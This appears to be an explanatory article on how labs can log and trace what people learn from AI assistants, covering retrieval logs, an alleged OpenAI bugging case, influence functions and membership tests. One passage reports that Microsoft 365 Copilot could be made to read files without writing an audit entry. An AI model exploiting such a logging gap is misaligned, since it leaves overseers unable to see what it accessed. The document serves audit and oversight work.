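A log entry proves only that the search service released one passage at a certain time under a certain account's access rights. The model may have ignored the passage when it wrote the answer, and Dana may have closed the window without reading any of it. Agents widen the gap between what the log records and what Dana reads. An agent that works overnight might fetch 2,000 passages under her name and give her a one-page summary.

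If the lab also keeps the answer, it can test whether a passage contributed to it. An engineer runs the original prompt again without passage 6, several times because a model's replies vary. If the new answers no longer include the reason for halving the learning rate, passage 6 probably supplied it. The test fails when passages 6 and 9 both give the reason, since removing only one leaves the reason in the answer. The test also requires the same release of the model. Asking the assistant to cite its sources is easier, but a model generates citations the same way as the rest of its text and can cite the wrong passage.

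The log can also understate what people learned. If Dana pastes the answer into a chat with three colleagues, the log won't show that they saw it. Each entry identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it.

### What an OpenAI engineer asked

The case of the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of searching for executives' travel plans shows several of these limits. The Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (13 October 2026) gives the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The alleged offence is therefore bugging a room, and the engineer's use of internal AI tools is part of the evidence.

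A court filing alleges that he used a tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which company officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers, The Indian Express reported. The complaint also describes questions about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI*.

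Kikar's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli news report on the court documents, dates the questions about meeting rooms to between 17 August and 16 September. The engineer allegedly asked where outside partners usually meet OpenAI staff, and for a list of that day's meetings in one room. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex and adds that he asked about a visit by Saudi ministry officials on 9 September, then sought any internal context on it, such as Slack messages.

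Prosecutors could hardly give such detail unless OpenAI had stored the prompts with a time and an account, but this is an inference, because neither the company nor the prosecutors have explained how they retrieved the questions. The published details describe what he asked much more fully than which documents came back, so the evidence looks more like saved prompts than a lookup log of the kind in the table above.

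The account problem arises in the same case. In the days before the recorder was installed, someone used a chatbot account belonging to the engineer's wife to ask about building a continuous audio recorder and encrypting its memory card. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors attribute those questions to the engineer in a court memorandum. The chatbot's records alone could not establish who asked them. Investigators also have camera footage of the engineer near the room, and a bag that contained his identification and a second recorder.

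OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that the arrested engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. That list does not include meetings or partnership terms. On 23 November prosecutors described evidence that a log of document lookups could not contain. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, and a photograph on his phone of what appears to be a confidential term sheet (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026).

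As far as anyone has reported, the saved questions didn't alert anyone in time either. The alleged queries began in mid-August, and staff found the recorder on 30 September during what Antena 3 calls a routine check. Individually, the questions look like those of someone booking a room.

He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. A judge ordered his release on bail on 24 November, and the trial is set to begin on 20 January, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week before the bail ruling, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

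### Reads that left no entry

A lookup log is only useful if the software writes to it every time. In July 2025 an employee of Pistachio, which sells security training and software for spotting suspicious behaviour by staff, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that he found the gap by accident, while trying to generate log entries to test a product. A user could also cause the gap on purpose, for any file.

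He reported it on 4 July to Microsoft, which told him a full fix would follow on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but gave it no number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, saying customers didn't need to install anything. On a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had found and reported the same problem a year earlier. If Pistachio's account of the exchange is accurate, any organisation that used Copilot before the fix may have gaps in its log and no way of knowing where they are.

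Even when Copilot wrote a log entry, it was recorded as a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access. Pistachio considers this correct, because the user never opened the file. But an investigator who searched only for ordinary file accesses would miss everything a person had read through Copilot.

A lab should have its document store, rather than the assistant, log each access. If the assistant keeps the log, a fault in the assistant can lose the entry and still deliver the answer. If the store writes the entry before it releases the passage, and releases nothing when it can't write, a logging fault makes the search fail, which somebody will notice.

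In a retrieval system, the record of who read what has to come from the search index. The indexer reads each document from the original file server once, so that server's log would show one program reading 900 files and nothing about the forty researchers. The index also has to receive the user's identity. If the assistant searches through a service account, the index will attribute all 10,000 reads a day to the assistant. A cache of earlier answers needs its own log, because a request answered from the cache never reaches the index.

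The assistant should still keep its own record of which passages entered each prompt, so that somebody can compare it with the audit log every night. The lab can also plant a test document, have a test account ask about it each morning, and check that the log shows the access. Either check would have been easy for a Copilot customer and might have exposed the gap.

To stop an administrator from quietly removing entries later, the log can chain them together. If H is the function that computes fingerprints, the code stored with entry i is

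code_i = H(entry_i, code_(i−1))

Changing or deleting entry 500 alters its code and every code after it, so the chain no longer matches a copy of the latest code kept elsewhere. The chain can't show whether the software failed to write an entry. Like a signed proof of deletion, it protects a statement against later changes but doesn't show that the statement was complete or true.

### What a lab can log about weights

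For a fine-tuned assistant, the lab can keep a list of every training file with its version and fingerprint, a record of which checkpoint each model came from, and a dated history of who could use each model. It can also save every prompt and answer with the account and time.

A fine-tuned model answers without selecting a document, so no log entry identifies the document behind an answer. In the one-weight example, every answer uses the final weight of 6, and both documents contributed to that weight.

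So an auditor can conclude from the log only that anyone who could use the model could have obtained anything it retained from the 900 documents. This resembles Microsoft's former advice to treat a tuned model as a copy of its data. The saved answers are much more specific because they show what the model gave each person. But the model may have made up some of its statements about project A, so an investigator has to check the answers against the documents before deciding that a secret got out.

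If somebody copies the weights, the lab's log shows that they were copied but not how the copy is used afterward, so the lab should log checkpoint downloads more strictly than access to any document in the training set.

### Tracing an answer back to training documents

Researchers have developed several partial substitutes for the missing entry. The simplest looks for stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text. *OLMoTrace*, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this within seconds for models trained on trillions of words or word pieces. It searches a sorted list of every position in the training text, much as a reader looks up a name in a directory. Its developers caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Matching would be almost instant on the example lab's collection of about 5.4 million words, but it would miss paraphrases.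 Comparing the embedding of an answer with those of all 18,000 passages would catch more of them.

A lab can sometimes establish that a person received a secret without proving which file taught it to the model. If an answer states a result that appears only in project A's documents, and the unmodified base model can't produce that result, then the person has received one of A's secrets. The source matters when the same result also appears in project B's files and the person was cleared for B.

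Influence estimates address cause directly. They approximate how the weights, and so the answer, would have differed without a given document. For a model fully trained on n documents,

estimated change in weights from removing document z = (1/n) × H⁻¹ × slope of the error on z

Here H measures how quickly the slope of the average error changes as the weights move. Suppose the lab keeps training the one-weight model in small steps until the weight settles at 7, halfway between 4 and 10, the values that best suit its two documents. H is 1, and the slope on the first document is 7 − 4 = 3. The formula predicts that removing this document would move the weight by 1.5, to 8.5. The weight would actually move by 3, to 10, because only the second document would be left, so the estimate has the right direction but half the right size.

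The error in the estimate for one document shrinks as the collection grows, and is about 0.1 percent in the same simple model with 900 documents. But for a whole project of 300 documents, the estimate is only two-thirds of the true change, so adding up the estimates for every file in project C would understate what C contributed.

For a large language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in their 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that the estimated influence of a training text fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the question. A note saying that a data mix caused a crash might therefore rank low for an answer that starts with the crash. Such estimates could help an investigator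 decide which files to read first, but they would be weak evidence against a named employee.

Planted markers answer a narrower question, which is whether a model trained on a certain file at all. Before training, the lab inserts a random string into the file, such as a nine-digit reference number. Afterwards it checks how probable the model finds that string compared with all the others it might have been. Carlini, Liu and colleagues defined the measure in *The Secret Sharer* (2019):

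exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

A nine-digit marker planted in a file is one of a billion possible strings, and its exposure measures how highly the model ranks it among them. The exposure is about 30 if the model ranks the marker first and 1 if it ranks it in the middle. A model that never saw the file has about one chance in a thousand of showing an exposure of 10 or higher. With a different marker in each project's files, the lab could check that a model retrained without project C shows no preference for C's markers. This check wouldn't show which answers drew on C, and it could miss what a model learned from C, since a model might learn a file's facts without memorising the marker.

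Markers are more useful on leaked documents, because the file server can give each reader a copy with slightly different wording, so a leaked copy can be traced to one person. Fine-tuning removes this advantage because everyone queries the same weights.

Membership tests try to detect training files without relying on planted markers, usually by checking whether the model predicts a text unusually well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several tests on models trained on a large public collection and reported that most barely beat guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger test that involves training many comparison models. In realistic settings, it still ranked a training document above an unseen one less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

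A test that is weak on single documents could still settle whether a model trained on a whole project. Suppose the test flags 60 percent of the files the model trained on and 40 percent of the others. Of project C's 300 files, it would flag about 180 if the model trained on C and about 120 if it didn't. The standard deviation of either count would be only about 8.5 if the files were independent. A project's files resemble one another, so the counts would vary more than that and the result would be less certain. An auditor could use such a test to check a training list that the lab supplied. The lab already has that list, and the test doesn't show who asked the model what.

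### Dana resigns

In November Dana leaves for a competitor. She worked on project A for six months before moving to B, and the lab wants to know what she saw of A.

With the lookup assistant, an investigator starts from its log. At 25 questions a day over 125 working days, Dana asked 3,125 questions and the search returned 31,250 passages, many of them repeatedly. Suppose these include 2,100 different passages from 190 of A's 300 documents. The file server's log shows that she opened 120 documents directly, 85 of which are among the 190. She therefore had some contact with 190 + 120 − 85 = 225 documents, and no record connects her with the other 75.

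The investigator should sort the 225 by priority, starting with the forty documents she downloaded, because she may still have them. The files she opened come next, followed by the passages whose content appears in her saved answers. Passages that the search fetched but the answers never used are the weakest evidence, and the lab would be overstating its case if it told her new employer she "had accessed" them. The investigator should also look for entries from A dated after the day she moved, since any would point to a stale permission.

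Prosecutors' account of a case at Google shows the limits of such a record. According to L'Orient Today, Google's security systems detected an engineer's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. Prosecutors allege that a personal device associated with her opened the sensitive documents in Iran that December. The log and the revocation had both worked, but copies of the documents had apparently already left the company.

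A departed employee may also get help from someone still at the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple alleges in a lawsuit that an engineer who left for OpenAI kept a company laptop and stayed close to an Apple employee who went on sharing internal information. In the example lab, a former teammate who shared information with Dana this way would appear in the log under their own name, with a valid permission, asking ordinary questions about their own project.

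With the fine-tuned assistant, the investigator has the same 3,125 questions and answers but no list of passages. Software can compare each answer with A's 6,000 passages and pick out, say, 600 answers with similar content. The investigator then puts those 600 questions to the base model and sets aside the ones it answers equally well, treating them as general knowledge. Some of the rest will match documents from both A and B. The result is a reasonable list of the information about A that she received from the assistant. The list doesn't identify passages or document versions, and compiling it requires the full text of every answer, whereas the lookup log can be checked using IDs.

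For the designs with removable parts, the record depends on what the software switched on for each question.

| Design | Most specific statement the log supports about one answer |
|---|---|
| Lookup | Passage 6 of A-112, version 3, was in the prompt |
| One fine-tuned model | The model had trained on all 900 documents |
| One adapter per project | The attached adapter had trained on A's 300 documents |
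| One adapter per mix of projects | The attached adapter had trained on, for example, A's and B's 600 documents |
| Password gate | The prompt contained A's key, but the weights had trained on all 900 documents |
| Facts in a database | The lookup returned one particular entry |

The fact database gives the most precise record, down to a single value, but only for facts that fit into a database entry. A mixture of experts could log the router's score for A's expert on each word, but a high score shows only that the router chose that expert, which may have supplied only grammar.

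The lab can find out what Dana heard in meetings or worked out for herself only by asking her, and it can start with specific entries in the log.

### What the logs give away

A log that makes this investigation possible is itself a confidential document. Even without the answers, the questions can reveal secrets. Anyone who reads "Why did the new data mix make training unstable?" learns that the lab tried a new mix and that it failed. Full prompts contain much more. If each holds ten passages of 300 words, the assistant's thousand daily questions add 3 million words to the log, so in under two working days it records as much text as the lab's entire collection. Much of that text is the same popular passages repeated, which is also a risk, because an intruder could count the repeats to rank what forty researchers find most useful.

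The lab can reduce the exposure by storing the log of IDs and fingerprints apart from the prompts and answers. The log can stay in one place for a long time, while the prompts and answers go into separate stores with the same access rules as the projects they draw on. An investigator then needs clearance for project A to read Dana's conversations about A. Each store can have its own encryption key, which the lab can destroy when it no longer needs the text. Somebody also has to log who reads the logs, and that record should belong to people outside the team that runs the assistant.

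Logs also record how people work. From Dana's 3,125 questions, a manager could learn what she didn't know, when she was at her desk and perhaps that she was preparing to leave. If researchers expect managers to read the logs, some will switch to a personal chatbot, where the lab has no log. Limiting searches of the log to named investigations, with a second person's approval, would help if staff know the rule and trust that it is followed.

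Automatic monitoring makes the problem worse, because leakers are rare. Suppose five people in a company of 5,000 are leaking secrets, and software flags 90 percent of leakers and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag four or five leakers and about fifty innocent people. Somebody then has to question them all, or search their messages, because of unusual reading habits, which in a research lab are often a sign of a good researcher.

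Deleting logs early protects secrets and staff, but it leaves little to show an investigator. On 3 December the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records are enough to reconstruct reliably what its AI system did and what people instructed and decided around its use. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memorandum mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model's supplier doesn't store prompts or outputs. The memorandum creates no new legal duty and doesn't prescribe how to keep records. A lab that runs its own models can choose how long to keep each kind of record. It might reasonably keep the IDs for years and the full text for months, and suspend deletion when somebody with access to a sensitive project resigns.
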